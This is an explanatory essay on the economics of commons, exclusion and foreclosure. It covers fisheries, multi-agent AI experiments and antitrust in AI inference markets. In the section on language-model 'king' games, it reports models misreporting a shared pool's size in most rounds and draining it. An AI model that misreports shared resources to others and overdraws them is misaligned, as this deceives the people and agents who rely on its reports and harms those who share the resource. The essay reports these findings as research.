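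Later economists found exceptions to Weitzman's result. De Meza and Gould (1987) identified several kinds of case in which everyone who loses free access ends up better off without compensation, sometimes even when the owner gains monopoly power. Baland and Bjorvatn (2013) explain how this can happen with renewable resources. A profit-seeking owner preserves the stock, which supports more jobs in later years, so villagers' early losses must be weighed against later employment. Those later jobs are little help to a family that can't get through the early years. Quaas and Stoeven (2013) describe the findings on wages as mixed and also count the effects on consumers and owners of capital.

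Governments can also reduce overuse without giving the resource to anyone. *A Free Lunch in the Commons* (Kotchen and Salant, 2009) derives conditions under which a tax or regulation that raises all users' costs also raises all their profits, even if they get none of the tax back. Each user can gain more from reduced crowding than the measure costs them, and consumers are no worse off.

Fisheries policy has often favoured the people who were allowed to keep fishing. As early as the 1960s, Bromley's *Economic Efficiency in Common Property Natural Resource Use* questioned the standard advice to restrict entry so that the remaining fishermen could earn more. *Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy*, published in Choices, is more sharply critical, calling American policy a "free gift" and tracing the mistake to Gordon's paper. Gordon's theory explains why limiting the number of boats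 creates a rent, but not why the boat owners in particular should receive it.

### Too many people with a veto

Exclusion can also fail when too many people hold the right to exclude. In the 1990s many Moscow shops stood empty while kiosks on the pavement outside were full of goods. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (Heller, 1998) attributes this to post-Soviet reforms that divided rights over the shops among several bodies, each of which could prevent a tenant from moving in. Heller called this an anticommons, the opposite of an open-access commons. Gathering the rights back into a usable bundle could be "brutal and slow".

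Buchanan and Yoon modeled the idea with a car park beside a village. If parking is free, cars crowd in until parking there is no better than parking a mile away. A single owner would charge enough to prevent that. Suppose instead that one person sells green tickets, another sells red ones, and a driver needs both. Each seller sets a price to maximize their own revenue, given the other's price.

The fishing example fits their formula directly, since each boat's catch is worth $10 - E$ after costs. If $n$ people each have a veto and sell their own ticket, each charges $10/(n+1)$. One owner would charge 5. Two charge about 3.3 each, or 6.7 together, because each ignores the income the other loses when the price rises. The table compares these veto holders with $n$ people who may each send as many boats as they like but can't exclude anyone.

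| Number of people | Boats if each may fish but not exclude | Boats if each has a veto | Total gain in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 22.2 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Very many | nearly 10 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

Overuse and underuse waste the same amount in this model, but only because the yield falls in a straight line. The model also assumes that the ticket sellers can't make a deal with each other and want money. Buchanan and Yoon apply it to building permits and to a resort in Sardinia that needed approval from several agencies, but they note that officials might be allowed to refuse only for cause and might not profit from refusing. An official who is a zealot may be impossible to buy out.

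Concentrated control can lower prices, despite the usual suspicion of it. If the green ticket seller bought out the red one, the price of parking would fall from 6.7 to 5, more drivers would get in, and the combined business would earn more than the two sellers did separately. The price would fall because a driver needs both tickets. If the sellers instead owned rival car parks and a driver needed only one, a merger would tend to raise the price.

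### What decides between the verdicts

Restricting access to a resource can prevent waste only if people were overusing it, and a crowd does not prove that they were. A resource is overused if the total return from it, after costs, would rise if one user left. This is true of the fishing ground with ten boats but not of a half-empty car park, where turning drivers away wastes spaces.

The same question is useful for compute. A customer who rents idle chips at a price that covers their cost takes nothing from other customers, so a provider that turns that customer away is closer to the monopolist than to the fishery owner. An overloaded server, such as the one in Bali and colleagues' test, can be more like the fishery, since limiting the heavy client may reduce the work the server has to redo.

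Even when a resource is overused, customers still need alternatives to its owner. An owner who competes with many similar suppliers profits mainly by ending the crowding, but one who controls the only supply can also profit by creating a shortage. In that case, giving one owner control to prevent overuse also lets that owner raise prices, and a cap on total use with several competing permit holders may work better.

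Neither condition protects the people who lose access, since total output can rise while they become poorer. Whether they share in the gain depends on who receives the new rights and on what terms. Hardin prefers injustice to ruin, but he assumes those are the only two choices. In the example, the owner could have compensated the villagers in full and still kept most of the profit.

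## What happens in experiments when some agents can shut others out?

The fishing examples assumed an owner who could work out the ideal number of boats and keep the rest away. Experiments can drop both assumptions. Researchers give several players a shared resource, let some or all of them shut others out, and record who does so and what happens to the resource. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) began this line of work for AI with software agents that learned only by trial and error.

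### Apples and a beam

The agents move around a grid collecting apples, which grow back faster near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing a new apple if at least five apples remain within two squares, 5% if three or four remain, and 1% if one or two remain. If none remain, nothing grows, so a stripped patch stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. The game therefore poses the same dilemma as Hardin's pasture.

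An agent can also fire a beam, which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit changes neither agent's score, but the target can't pick while it is out, and the shooter loses the time it spent aiming. The shooter can benefit only from the other agent's absence, so the beam is almost purely a tool for exclusion.

An agent's own score was a poor guide to how the group was doing, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures.

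| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Apples that all agents together collect per step |
| Equality | How evenly the agents' totals are spread |
| Sustainability | The average time at which agents collect apples, which is early if they strip the map |
| Peace | The average number of agents in play and not in time-out |

If $R_i$ is the total that agent $i$ collects and there are $N$ agents, equality is

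$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

It equals 1 when all totals are the same. If one agent out of twelve took everything, it would be 1/12, or about 0.08.

Each agent trained separately on its own score and could not communicate with the others. For roughly the first 900 episodes (complete plays of the game), apples stayed plentiful and the total harvest was near its peak. The agents began by moving at random and soon stopped firing the beam because it gained them nothing. They then became so good at finding dense clusters of apples that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

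The agents began learning to use the beam around episode 1,500. At first they fired it when apples were scarce, to stop a neighbour from taking one they could reach themselves. Later they also fired it when apples were plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their starting levels. Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to having fewer agents on the map while others were in time-out, which gave apples time to regrow. When the researchers repeated the training without the beam, the agents often stripped the map before the episode ended.

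### Giving the beam to one agent

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, as the theory of sole ownership predicts. To test whether something like ownership could emerge in a group, the researchers put twelve agents on a large map and let only one of them use the beam.

That agent took over one part of the map and kept the others out. It covered less ground than they did but collected more apples. It generally maintained a healthy stock of apples inside its territory, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest, which was most of the map.

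The other eleven agents may still have gained from their neighbour's beam. Perolat and colleagues estimated the average return to users and non-users of the beam for every possible mix. In groups late in training, users did better than non-users whatever the mix, so each agent would choose to use the beam, and the only stable outcome is that they all do. Yet the average return across the whole group was highest when seven agents did not use it.

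When more than five agents went without the beam and one of them started using it, the remaining non-users did better, probably because a user keeps mostly to its own territory and puts some of their competitors in time-out. Existing users did worse, presumably because they faced another agent that could remove them. On these estimates, a few agents with the power to exclude helped everyone, but others still had an incentive to acquire that power after a few had it.

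### When a territory is easy to guard

In a further experiment, all twelve agents could use the beam, and the maps varied in how easily agents could defend a territory. Walls divided each of three maps into four regions, and the fourth map had no interior walls.

| Map | Lead of the agent that did best early on |
|---|---|
| One entrance to each region | Large, but temporary |
| One entrance to each region, with one region richer in apples | Lasting; the others never caught up |
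| Three entrances to each region | None |
| No interior walls | None |

Inequality was higher on the two maps where a region had a single entrance. The agents had identical abilities, so the winner was whichever one first learned to hold a region. Its lead lasted only on the map where one region was also richer than the rest, and one map is weak evidence of how long such leads last.

### People at the same kind of screen

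The apple game resembles experiments that Marco Janssen, Elinor Ostrom and others had run with people. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) put 165 Indiana University students in groups of five. Each student steered a dot around a shared field and picked up tokens worth a cent each. Tokens grew back faster beside other tokens. In the first round anyone could harvest anywhere. The groups emptied the field in 82 seconds on average and had nothing to harvest for the next few minutes.

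For the second round, the experimenters gave nine groups private plots, one-fifth of the field for each student. Another 20 groups voted on the same arrangement. A student who wanted plots had to pay 50 tokens, and the group got them if at least three of its five members paid. Nine groups voted the plots in and eleven did not. (The remaining four groups kept open access without a vote.)

| Second round | Tokens per person | Seconds until the last token |
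|---|---|---|
| Group did not adopt plots | 178 | 86 |
| Group voted plots in | 278 | 290 |
| Experimenters imposed plots | 289 | 319 |

Groups that had plots imposed on them did about as well as groups that voted for plots, so the gain seems to have come from the boundaries rather than from the kind of group that votes for them.

The boundaries were also easy to cross, since the computer detected only one in ten thefts from other students' plots. The fine rose from 5 tokens to 10 and then 15. Until a student's first fine, each stolen token was worth half a token on average after subtracting the expected fine. Students stole an average of about 16 tokens, mostly from just across the border, but 30% never stole.

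When open access returned in the third round, most of the gain disappeared. Groups that had voted for plots collected 892 tokens in the first round, 1,390 with plots, and 1,002 after losing them. In groups that had experienced plots, shares were also more unequal than in the first round. Students who had voted for plots kept harvesting cautiously, which left more for those who had voted against them.

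Some groups drew boundaries without anyone to enforce them. In *TURFS in the lab*, Janssen and Ostrom (2008) kept the resource open throughout but let some groups talk face to face. These groups divided up the space and slowed their harvesting by informal agreement, while groups that could not talk quickly used up the resource.

Fines raised harvests much less than discussion did. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan, Lee and Ostrom, 2010), players could pay one token to take two from another player. Discussion before a period raised a group's harvest by about 92 tokens, from a base of about 298. The power to fine raised it by about 4, well within the margin of error. Players who were fined without any discussion could not tell whether they had picked too fast, too much or in the wrong place, and they went on to behave no differently from the others.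 The beam in the apple game worked even if the target learned nothing from it, because it stopped the target from harvesting.

### Language models without the power to exclude

GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, has language-model agents share a commons. In the fishery version used in *Social Priors* (2026), five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches and then discuss what to do next, and the fish left in the lake double, up to 100 tons. Starting from a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. A run lasts 12 months but ends early if the stock collapses (*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

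*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the original groups failed to preserve the fish. In the paper's own experiment, four agents had equal access to an energy reserve and could not talk or shut each other out. Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve as long as demand stayed within what it could replenish. When demand exceeded that level by 10% or 20%, all three overdrew it. The agents could have cut their consumption, and the researchers calculated that a group that did so could have sustained the reserve.

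### A king at the pool

Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, tested unequal power in a one-off game with four human players. The group starts with a pool of $120. Every $3 a player takes is worth only $1 to that player, and the four share what is left equally. In one version, a "king" moves last, sees what remains, and may take all of it. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, reports that human kings took $18.16 on average from a jointly owned pool, but only $0.63 from a fund the others had paid into with their own money.

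Borah turned the common-pool version into a 12-round game for four copies of the same language model. The money left in the pool doubles between rounds, up to $120, and the game ends if less than $12 is left. Ordinary members may take up to $30 a round. A "boss" has the same limit but moves last, and a "king" moves last with no limit. In another version, only the king knows how much is in the pool, and announces a figure to the others. Eleven models played each version five times. The table shows, for six of the models, the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

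| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across eleven models, the survival rate was 72.7% lower with a king than among equals, and 87.3% lower when the king could also misreport the pool. For the six models in the table, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds.

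Most of these kings also made themselves poorer. With four of the six models, the whole group earned less with a king than the average member earned without one. GPT-4o-mini's groups earned $42 in total with a king, compared with $258 per member without one. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time in a separate 50-question test, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain this. The word "king" doesn't explain it either, at least for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose results barely changed when Borah replaced the titles with letters.

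Most kings ruined the pool while the armed agent preserved its orchard, and a difference in their powers may help explain why. The king can take without limit but can't keep anyone out, which in Schlager and Ostrom's terms is a right of withdrawal without a right of exclusion. The other three draw from the pool first in every round, so they can take whatever the king leaves. The armed agent, with its beam, could leave apples standing and come back for them. The comparison is loose, because the agents in the apple game also had thousands of episodes to learn that conservation benefited them, while the language models had a single run.

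### Voting a member out

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, instead gave the group the power to exclude members. Five agents share a GovSim lake, and each needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that falls short and has no savings left is permanently eliminated. After each harvest, agents may propose laws, written as short computer programs, which can cap catches, redistribute savings or exile members. They see the results of a trial run, then decide by majority vote. Rehm tested eight models, five times each, with and without the power to make laws.

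| Lake | Sustainable catch (five agents need 35) | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinking further ("fatal") | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

A group counts as surviving if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if it has exiled someone. On the abundant lake, laws raised the survival rate by 22.5 percentage points, a promising but uncertain result. Only the group with laws survived in 12 matched pairs of runs, and only the group without them survived in 3. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.21).

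Even at its smallest, the fatal lake could feed four agents if they kept it full, so exiling one member in time might have saved the rest. The agents often proposed exile but seldom approved it. Across the three lakes, exile bills whose trial run identified a victim made up 16.9% of proposals, and 1.6% of them passed. Of 118 such bills on the fatal lake, 91 would have removed at least two members at once, more than a full lake would have required.

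Rehm then let one agent enact laws without a vote. Every exile bill became law, but survival on the fatal lake reached only 15%, not significantly better than under majority rule. Agents with this power enacted slightly fewer laws overall, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of concentrated power.

Two other changes each raised survival on that lake to 27.5%. One let the models reason at length before deciding, and all eleven surviving groups had removed members. The other gave the group a shared reserve of 100 units at the start, and ten of the eleven surviving groups kept all five agents. The reserve therefore improved survival as much as exile did.

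The agents' willingness to exclude also depended heavily on how Rehm presented the decision. In a separate test, one exile law won 8% approval when the ballot named the agent to be exiled, and 55% when the ballot named nobody and the removal would come later. In the deferred form, agents approved a law that would remove themselves as readily as one that would remove another agent. Telling voters that exile required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning cut approval for removing another agent by 28 points, while telling them that the exiled agent would not survive cut it by only 10.

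### From games to shared quotas

A company that runs several AI agents on one daily allowance of API credits, which pay for requests to an outside service, has an arrangement much like Borah's. Its agents are also the same kind of system as the experimental subjects, so the results should apply to it more directly than findings about students apply to fishing crews. They suggest capping each agent's use, especially if an agent can see how much remains after the others have drawn from the allowance. GPT-5's groups always survived with a boss who moved last under the common limit, and never with a king who had no limit. But the older GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 under a king, so a company would need to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

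The company can impose a cap while it controls all the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that no organisation can do this alone when several deploy agents in a shared environment. The organisations would have to agree on the limits, and Rehm's results suggest that letting the agents vote on them would work poorly when resources are scarce.

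The collapses are less relevant to a daily allowance of credits, which renews each morning however heavily the agents used it. If one agent drains the allowance, the others lose a day's work, but future allowances are unaffected. A shared battery that wears out when users run it down is more like the lake.

These games resemble competition between firms even less. The armed agent's territory did well because apples regrow, and a company that controls chips has no regrowing stock to protect. The territory's success is therefore no reason to expect one dominant cloud provider to manage capacity better than several would. The games also have no customers who could end up paying more. A firm that loses access to an input can look for another supplier, build its own, merge or sue, but the agents shut out of the orchard had none of these options. The walled maps do suggest that a firm could gain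 a lasting advantage by controlling an input that is easy to guard and better than anything rivals can get elsewhere.

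## When does control of an input shut out rivals, and when is it only success?

A company can lose customers because a competitor has a better product, or because a competitor has cut off something the company needs. Its sales figures may look the same either way. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm denies rivals all or part of their access to an input or to customers, so that they compete less effectively. The risk is greatest at a bottleneck, an input or interface that rivals need and cannot easily replace or bypass.

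American courts have often treated any loss to rivals as a loss of competition. In 1949 the Supreme Court struck down contracts in which independent petrol stations promised to sell only Standard Oil of California's brand. It held that the contracts were illegal because they affected a substantial portion of trade, and required no proof that competition had diminished or probably would. In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) proposed that courts instead ask whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raised competitors' costs and, if so, whether that let the firm raise its own price above the competitive level. The first question would normally clear a firm that wins customers with a cheaper product, since its rivals' costs haven't changed. They expected few claims of exclusion to meet both conditions.

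### Why refuse a paying customer?

Economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that a monopolist rarely gains from excluding a rival by refusing to supply it, because a chain of production contains only one monopoly profit to take.

The monopoly example from the discussion of fisheries illustrates this. In it, $Q$ units sell at a price of $12 - Q$ and cost 2 each to make. Suppose that half of this cost is a chip that only one firm makes, and the other half is assembly, which anyone can do. If the chip maker refuses to supply other assemblers and does all the work itself, it sells 5 units at 7 and earns 25. If it instead leaves assembly to competing firms and charges them 6 a chip, they add their cost of 1, the price is again 7, and the chip maker again earns 25. If those firms then halved their assembly cost to 0.5, the chip maker could earn about 27.6 by supplying them, compared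 with 25 by refusing.

The result depends on the chip maker being free to set its price. Suppose a regulator or an old contract caps the chip's price at 3. Assemblers then sell at 4, buyers take 8 units, and the chip maker earns only 16. It can get back to 25 by refusing to supply anyone.

The Chicago result also assumes that every unit needs exactly one chip. If assemblers can design products that use fewer chips, a high chip price leads them to do so, and the chip maker may prefer to take over assembly. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, accept the result for an input monopolist whose customers use inputs in fixed proportions with constant returns to scale, but write that few industries fit that description. An assembler that does well may also learn to make chips, so a refusal that gains nothing this year can still protect the 25 in later years.

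Anyone who claims that a refusal to deal is harmful therefore has to explain why the owner couldn't have made the same profit through the price it charges for the input. Whether the law should then force the owner to deal is a separate question.

### Making rivals more expensive to run

A firm can also raise its rivals' costs while leaving them in business. Salop and Scheffman compare this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until a competitor gives up. A large predator loses money faster than its smaller victim and can only hope to recover it later. But a rival whose costs rise cuts its output right away, so the other firm can raise its price or take more of the market. Raising rivals' costs may also be cheap. For example, a compulsory product standard can shut out rivals at virtually no cost to the dominant firm.

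Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. When the small firms' costs rise, they supply less at any price and leave more demand for the dominant firm. The strategy pays if, at the dominant firm's old output, the price rises by more than its own average cost:

$$\frac{\Delta MC_F}{1 + \dfrac{\varepsilon}{(1-\sigma)\,\varepsilon_s}} > \Delta AC_D$$

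Here $\Delta MC_F$ is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, $\Delta AC_D$ the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and $\sigma$ the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, buyers cut their purchases by $\varepsilon$% and the small firms expand their supply by $\varepsilon_s$%.

Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, the elasticity of demand $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the small firms' elasticity of supply $\varepsilon_s$ is 2. Adding 1 to the small firms' marginal cost raises the price by about 0.62, so raising their costs is profitable if it costs the dominant firm less than 0.62 per unit. If buyers are more willing to go without, so that $\varepsilon$ is 2, the price rises by only 0.29.

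Salop and Scheffman mention an industry-wide wage contract that, according to one economist's analysis, raised costs more for small, labour-intensive producers than for large, mechanized ones. Their 1987 paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies*, applies the theory to "overbuying", in which a firm buys more of an input than it needs in order to raise the price rivals pay. This works best if the rivals depend on the input more than the buyer does.

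Paying a supplier to turn rivals away is more direct. In a shorter version of their article, Krattenmaker and Salop cite the aluminium producer Alcoa, which allegedly paid electric utilities to withhold power from its competitors. Such a payment buys no electricity, so it is about as purely exclusionary as a contract can be. A company that simply uses a lot of power in its smelter, by contrast, may raise its neighbours' bills unintentionally.

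Many contracts both make a firm more efficient and shut out its rivals. A manufacturer that locks in a long-term supply may run its plant more cheaply and leave its rivals with worse suppliers. The law professor Wesley Liebeler objected that Krattenmaker and Salop would accept efficiency as a defence only in "extreme circumstances", and would then count only cost savings that lowered prices directly. His objection has some force if such contracts are mostly efficient, but Salop and Scheffman offered equations and court cases and did not estimate how often firms raise rivals' costs or how much buyers lose.

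### Contracts that buyers would be better off refusing

The Chicago argument also covers exclusive contracts. In the example above, a monopoly costs buyers 37.5 and earns the monopolist only 25, so the monopolist can't afford to pay buyers enough to give up a cheaper alternative. If they sign, they must be getting something else of value, such as better service.

That reasoning fails when one buyer's decision to sign affects the others. Suppose an incumbent sells to five buyers, each with the demand in the example. An entrant would charge them little more than cost, but it needs at least three customers to pay for its factory. The incumbent can therefore keep it out by signing three buyers. Fully compensating those three costs the incumbent 112.5, but it earns 125 from all five, so it still profits. The two who didn't sign also pay the monopoly price but receive no compensation.

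The incumbent can pay much less than that for the signatures. A buyer who expects the others to sign also expects the entrant to stay away, and will sign for almost nothing. All five buyers would do better if they all refused, but none of them can bring that about alone. Economists call this naked exclusion. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed in 2000 that the incumbent can approach the buyers one at a time, and then it doesn't need them to start out expecting the others to sign. The first buyer knows that refusing would gain it nothing, because the incumbent could afford to sign three of the other four.

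The scheme works only if the entrant needs scale and no single buyer is large enough to provide it. A buyer that could keep the entrant's factory busy by itself would refuse to sign. Jackson and Hogg (2025), in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background note for the OECD, report that only the largest technology firms have deployed custom-designed AI chips in their services, such as Google's tensor processing units, because the upfront costs are so high. Google is therefore unlikely to be a victim of such contracts, while a small developer that wants an alternative chip depends on enough other customers wanting it too.

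### Buying an input to keep it from an entrant

A firm can exclude a competitor without any contract by buying the input itself. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analysed this strategy in 1982, using patents as their example. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 and a scarce input comes up for sale. If an entrant gets it, the two firms compete and earn 40 each, so the entrant will bid up to 40. The monopolist would lose 60, so it will bid up to 60. It wins at a price just above 40, even if it then leaves the input idle.

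If $\pi_M$ is the monopoly profit and $\pi_I$ and $\pi_E$ are what the incumbent and the entrant would earn as competitors, the incumbent outbids the entrant when

$$\pi_M - \pi_I > \pi_E, \quad \text{or} \quad \pi_M > \pi_I + \pi_E$$

This usually holds when the two firms would sell similar products, because competition between them would pass some of the profit to buyers. It fails if the entrant would bring in many new customers or produce much more cheaply. If each firm would earn 55 after entry, the entrant would bid up to 55 and the incumbent only up to 45.

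Real cases are hard to verify. In 1976 the American Romanoff Caviar Company said it had developed a synthetic caviar to sell at a quarter of the old price, but would not release it unless the Soviet Union introduced one first. Rasmusen (1999), in *Entry*, presents the story as typical and doubts everyone's claims, since all of them had strategic reasons for making them. Rasmusen also notes that leaving an invention unused can save society money if using it would cost a lot and add little.

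The purchase is also less attractive if the incumbent must keep repeating it. At 40 each time, three purchases would cost 120, more than the monopoly is worth. Rodriguez (1997), in *Auctions of Licences and Market Structure*, analyses this more carefully for licences auctioned one after another. Each licence lets its holder sell as much as it likes, so a firm that already has one has no reason to buy another except to keep a rival out.

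With linear demand and a monopoly profit of 100, Rodriguez's formulas give each firm about 44 if two compete, 25 if three do and 16 if four do. Once one entrant buys a licence, other entrants buy all the later ones. A firm bidding for the first of three licences therefore expects to share the market with three others, and offers only 16. If the monopolist buys that licence, entrants offer 25 for the second, and if it buys that too, they offer 44 for the third.

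| Licences for sale | Cost of buying them all | Profit left to the monopolist | Its profit if it lets entrants in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 56 | 44 |
| 2 | 69 | 31 | 25 |
| 3 | 85 | 15 | 16 |

The monopolist buys the licences if the seller offers one or two, but leaves them to entrants if the seller offers three. Two licences bring in 69 from the monopolist, while three would bring in only about 48 from entrants, so a seller who wants the most revenue offers two. A supplier of scarce capacity can thus profit from its customer's monopoly.

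Tougher competition would change the result. If rivals cut prices to cost, an entrant would expect no profit and bid almost nothing for a licence, so the monopolist could buy any number of them cheaply.

Spare capacity also showed whether someone had locked others out of the shared cluster or it was only crowded. Pre-emption falls between these two cases, since the incumbent will buy up a little extra capacity, but a lot of it defeats the strategy. Krishna (1993), in *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations*, likewise found that the usual argument for a lasting monopoly fails when many units arrive in sequence. Keeping a competitor out now changes the price of keeping one out later, and the incumbent may do it only at the final sale. However, repeated sales don't always spread ownership. Krishna (1999), in *Auctions with endogenous valuations*, showed that one of two initially equal bidders ends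 up with all the capacity if, in the final stage, each extra unit adds more profit than the one before.

Pre-emption also works poorly when there are already several incumbents. In Rodriguez's example, two incumbents would each lose about 19 if a third firm entered, while the newcomer would gain 25. Each incumbent would like the other to buy the licence, and neither will pay enough to outbid the newcomer. Buying up supply can even attract new producers. Dana and Spier show that a firm with no cost advantage and no distribution of its own may start producing because two incumbents will each pay to keep its output from the other.

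Two replies to Gilbert and Newbery are specific to patents. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, traced their result to an assumption that nobody can transfer a patent later. If owners can sell their rights, the more efficient inventor wins the race, even if the monopolist ends up using the invention. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, found that when the timing of success is uncertain, the incumbent gets the patent less than half the time. The incumbent already earns profits, so it has less reason to hurry. Reinganum's result carries over poorly to an auction of existing chips, where the highest bidder wins for certain.

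### Tests for exclusionary conduct

Courts and economists have proposed several tests for separating exclusion from ordinary competition. Under a simple profit-sacrifice test, conduct is suspect if the firm gave up profit in the short run. The no-economic-sense test condemns conduct that would have lost money if it had not driven rivals out. Another test protects only rivals that are as efficient as the firm. Under a consumer-harm test, conduct is suspect if it leaves buyers with higher prices or worse products. The table applies each test to three kinds of conduct.

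| Test | Buying an input and leaving it idle | Backing a standard that is costly only for rivals | Spending heavily on a better product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit sacrifice | Suspect | Cleared if it cost the firm little | Suspect |
| No economic sense | Suspect | Cleared if it brought the firm any small benefit | Cleared |
| Equally efficient competitor | Suspect if the entrant was as efficient | Suspect if an equally efficient rival would bear the cost | Usually cleared |
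| Consumer harm | Suspect if entry would have lowered prices | Suspect if prices rise without enough improvement in quality | Cleared unless later price rises outweigh the better product |

The profit-sacrifice test wrongly flags research as exclusionary, because research always costs money before it earns any. The no-economic-sense test avoids this error by ignoring the gains from exclusion, but it still misses exclusion that costs the firm little. This gap is serious if Salop and Scheffman are right that raising rivals' costs can be inexpensive and pay off immediately.

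A test that protects only equally efficient rivals can also allow harm to buyers. Suppose an incumbent can make a product for 2 and its only competitor needs 4. The competitor keeps the price at about 4. If the incumbent gets rid of the competitor, the price rises to 7 in the example market, and the buyers' gain falls from 32 to 12.5. The test does not protect these buyers, because the competitor was less efficient.

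A test that compares a firm's prices with its costs lets the firm tell in advance what it may do, because it knows its own costs. Areeda and Turner (1975) used such a test to distinguish competitive from predatory pricing. Salop and Scheffman answer that these comparisons can't distinguish a price cut from a cost increase. Raising rivals' costs generally raises prices, so courts often don't have to make the difficult trade-off between lower prices now and higher prices later.

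The consumer-harm test gives the right answer when the rival is inefficient, and Krattenmaker and Salop's question about power over price is similar. But the consumer-harm test requires estimating what prices would otherwise have been, which a firm can rarely do with confidence before it acts. For the purchase of a scarce input, the no-economic-sense test seems the most practical starting point, because a court can check whether the buyer had any use for what it bought. A buyer that does use the input may still have paid extra to keep it from others, and then the court has to look at prices.

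### Worse service instead of higher prices

Several AI companies sell inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, to outside developers through an application programming interface (API). They also offer assistants and coding tools that compete with those developers' products. In the working paper *The Inference Bottleneck* (April 2026), Besanson models when such a company would profit from giving rival developers worse service than it gives its own products.

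The model has one provider and several identical rivals that depend on it. The quality of application $i$ is

$$Q_i = \alpha q_i + (1-\alpha)e_i$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of the inference it receives, $e_i$ is the developer's own effort, and $\alpha$ is the weight of inference in the finished product. The provider first sets an access price and the quality of service for itself and for rivals. Rivals then decide whether to enter. Finally, the active firms choose their effort and prices, and consumers pick an application. The main result is a formula for the gap between the service the provider gives itself, $q_U$, and the service it gives a rival:

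$$q_U - q_i = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left\{\alpha\, m_U s_U\big[(1-s_U)+s\big] - \frac{p\,\rho\,\eta}{q_i}\right\}$$

The first term in the braces is what the provider gains by drawing users to its own application. It grows with the margin on that application, $m_U$, and depends on the market shares of the provider's application, $s_U$, and of each rival, $s$. The second term is the revenue the provider loses when poor service keeps developers away. It grows with the access price $p$, the probability $\rho$ that a rival enters, and the sensitivity $\eta$ of entry to quality. The factor $\gamma$ measures how steeply the cost of quality rises. Discrimination is therefore profitable when the provider earns a high margin on its own application, charges little for access, and sells to developers who have no alternative provider. Besanson derives these effects while holding market shares and rivals'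 service quality fixed, although both would change in equilibrium.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026), a companion essay with the same main title, explains why a provider with a bottleneck might degrade service. By the Chicago argument, it should simply charge more for access instead. A provider can vary response time, error rates, the amount of text a model accepts, and access to new features, all without changing its posted price. Outsiders can't easily see how it ranks requests in the queue, and it can plausibly blame any difference on capacity, safety or the prevention of abuse. In the formal model, poor service also discourages rivals from improving their products, because improvements would win them fewer customers.

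The incentive is probably weaker in practice than in the model, where a developer pays the same amount for access however many users it attracts. Actual providers charge largely by the token, as Besanson and Celani note, so a provider loses revenue whenever a user leaves a rival's application, even if the rival stays in business. The model also has only one provider. Besanson acknowledges that the incentive weakens where developers can use software that sends requests to whichever provider suits them.

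Besanson then gives companies an implied gap in service quality, on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer products. The formula doesn't produce these numbers. With the paper's own values for Google ($\alpha = 0.8$, $m_U = 0.4$, $\gamma = 1$ and 20 rivals), the first term can't exceed about 0.08 at any market share, even before subtracting the lost revenue. Solving for the rivals' service quality as well makes the gap negative, which would mean no discrimination against them. The direction of the incentives is still informative, but the formula doesn't support the ranking of companies.

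As of April 2026, according to Besanson, nobody had systematically measured in public data how much service differs between a company's own product and its API. An auditor could send identical requests through both at the same time of day and repeat this for months. Besanson and Celani suggest flagging differences of more than 15% in the time taken by the slowest responses, or in the rate of refused requests, if they persist for seven days without a documented reason. A company's own product may be faster for innocent reasons, such as running in the same building as the model or sharing stored results with it.

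Jackson and Hogg reported in late 2025 that competition enforcement in AI infrastructure had been limited across OECD countries, although some investigations were under way.

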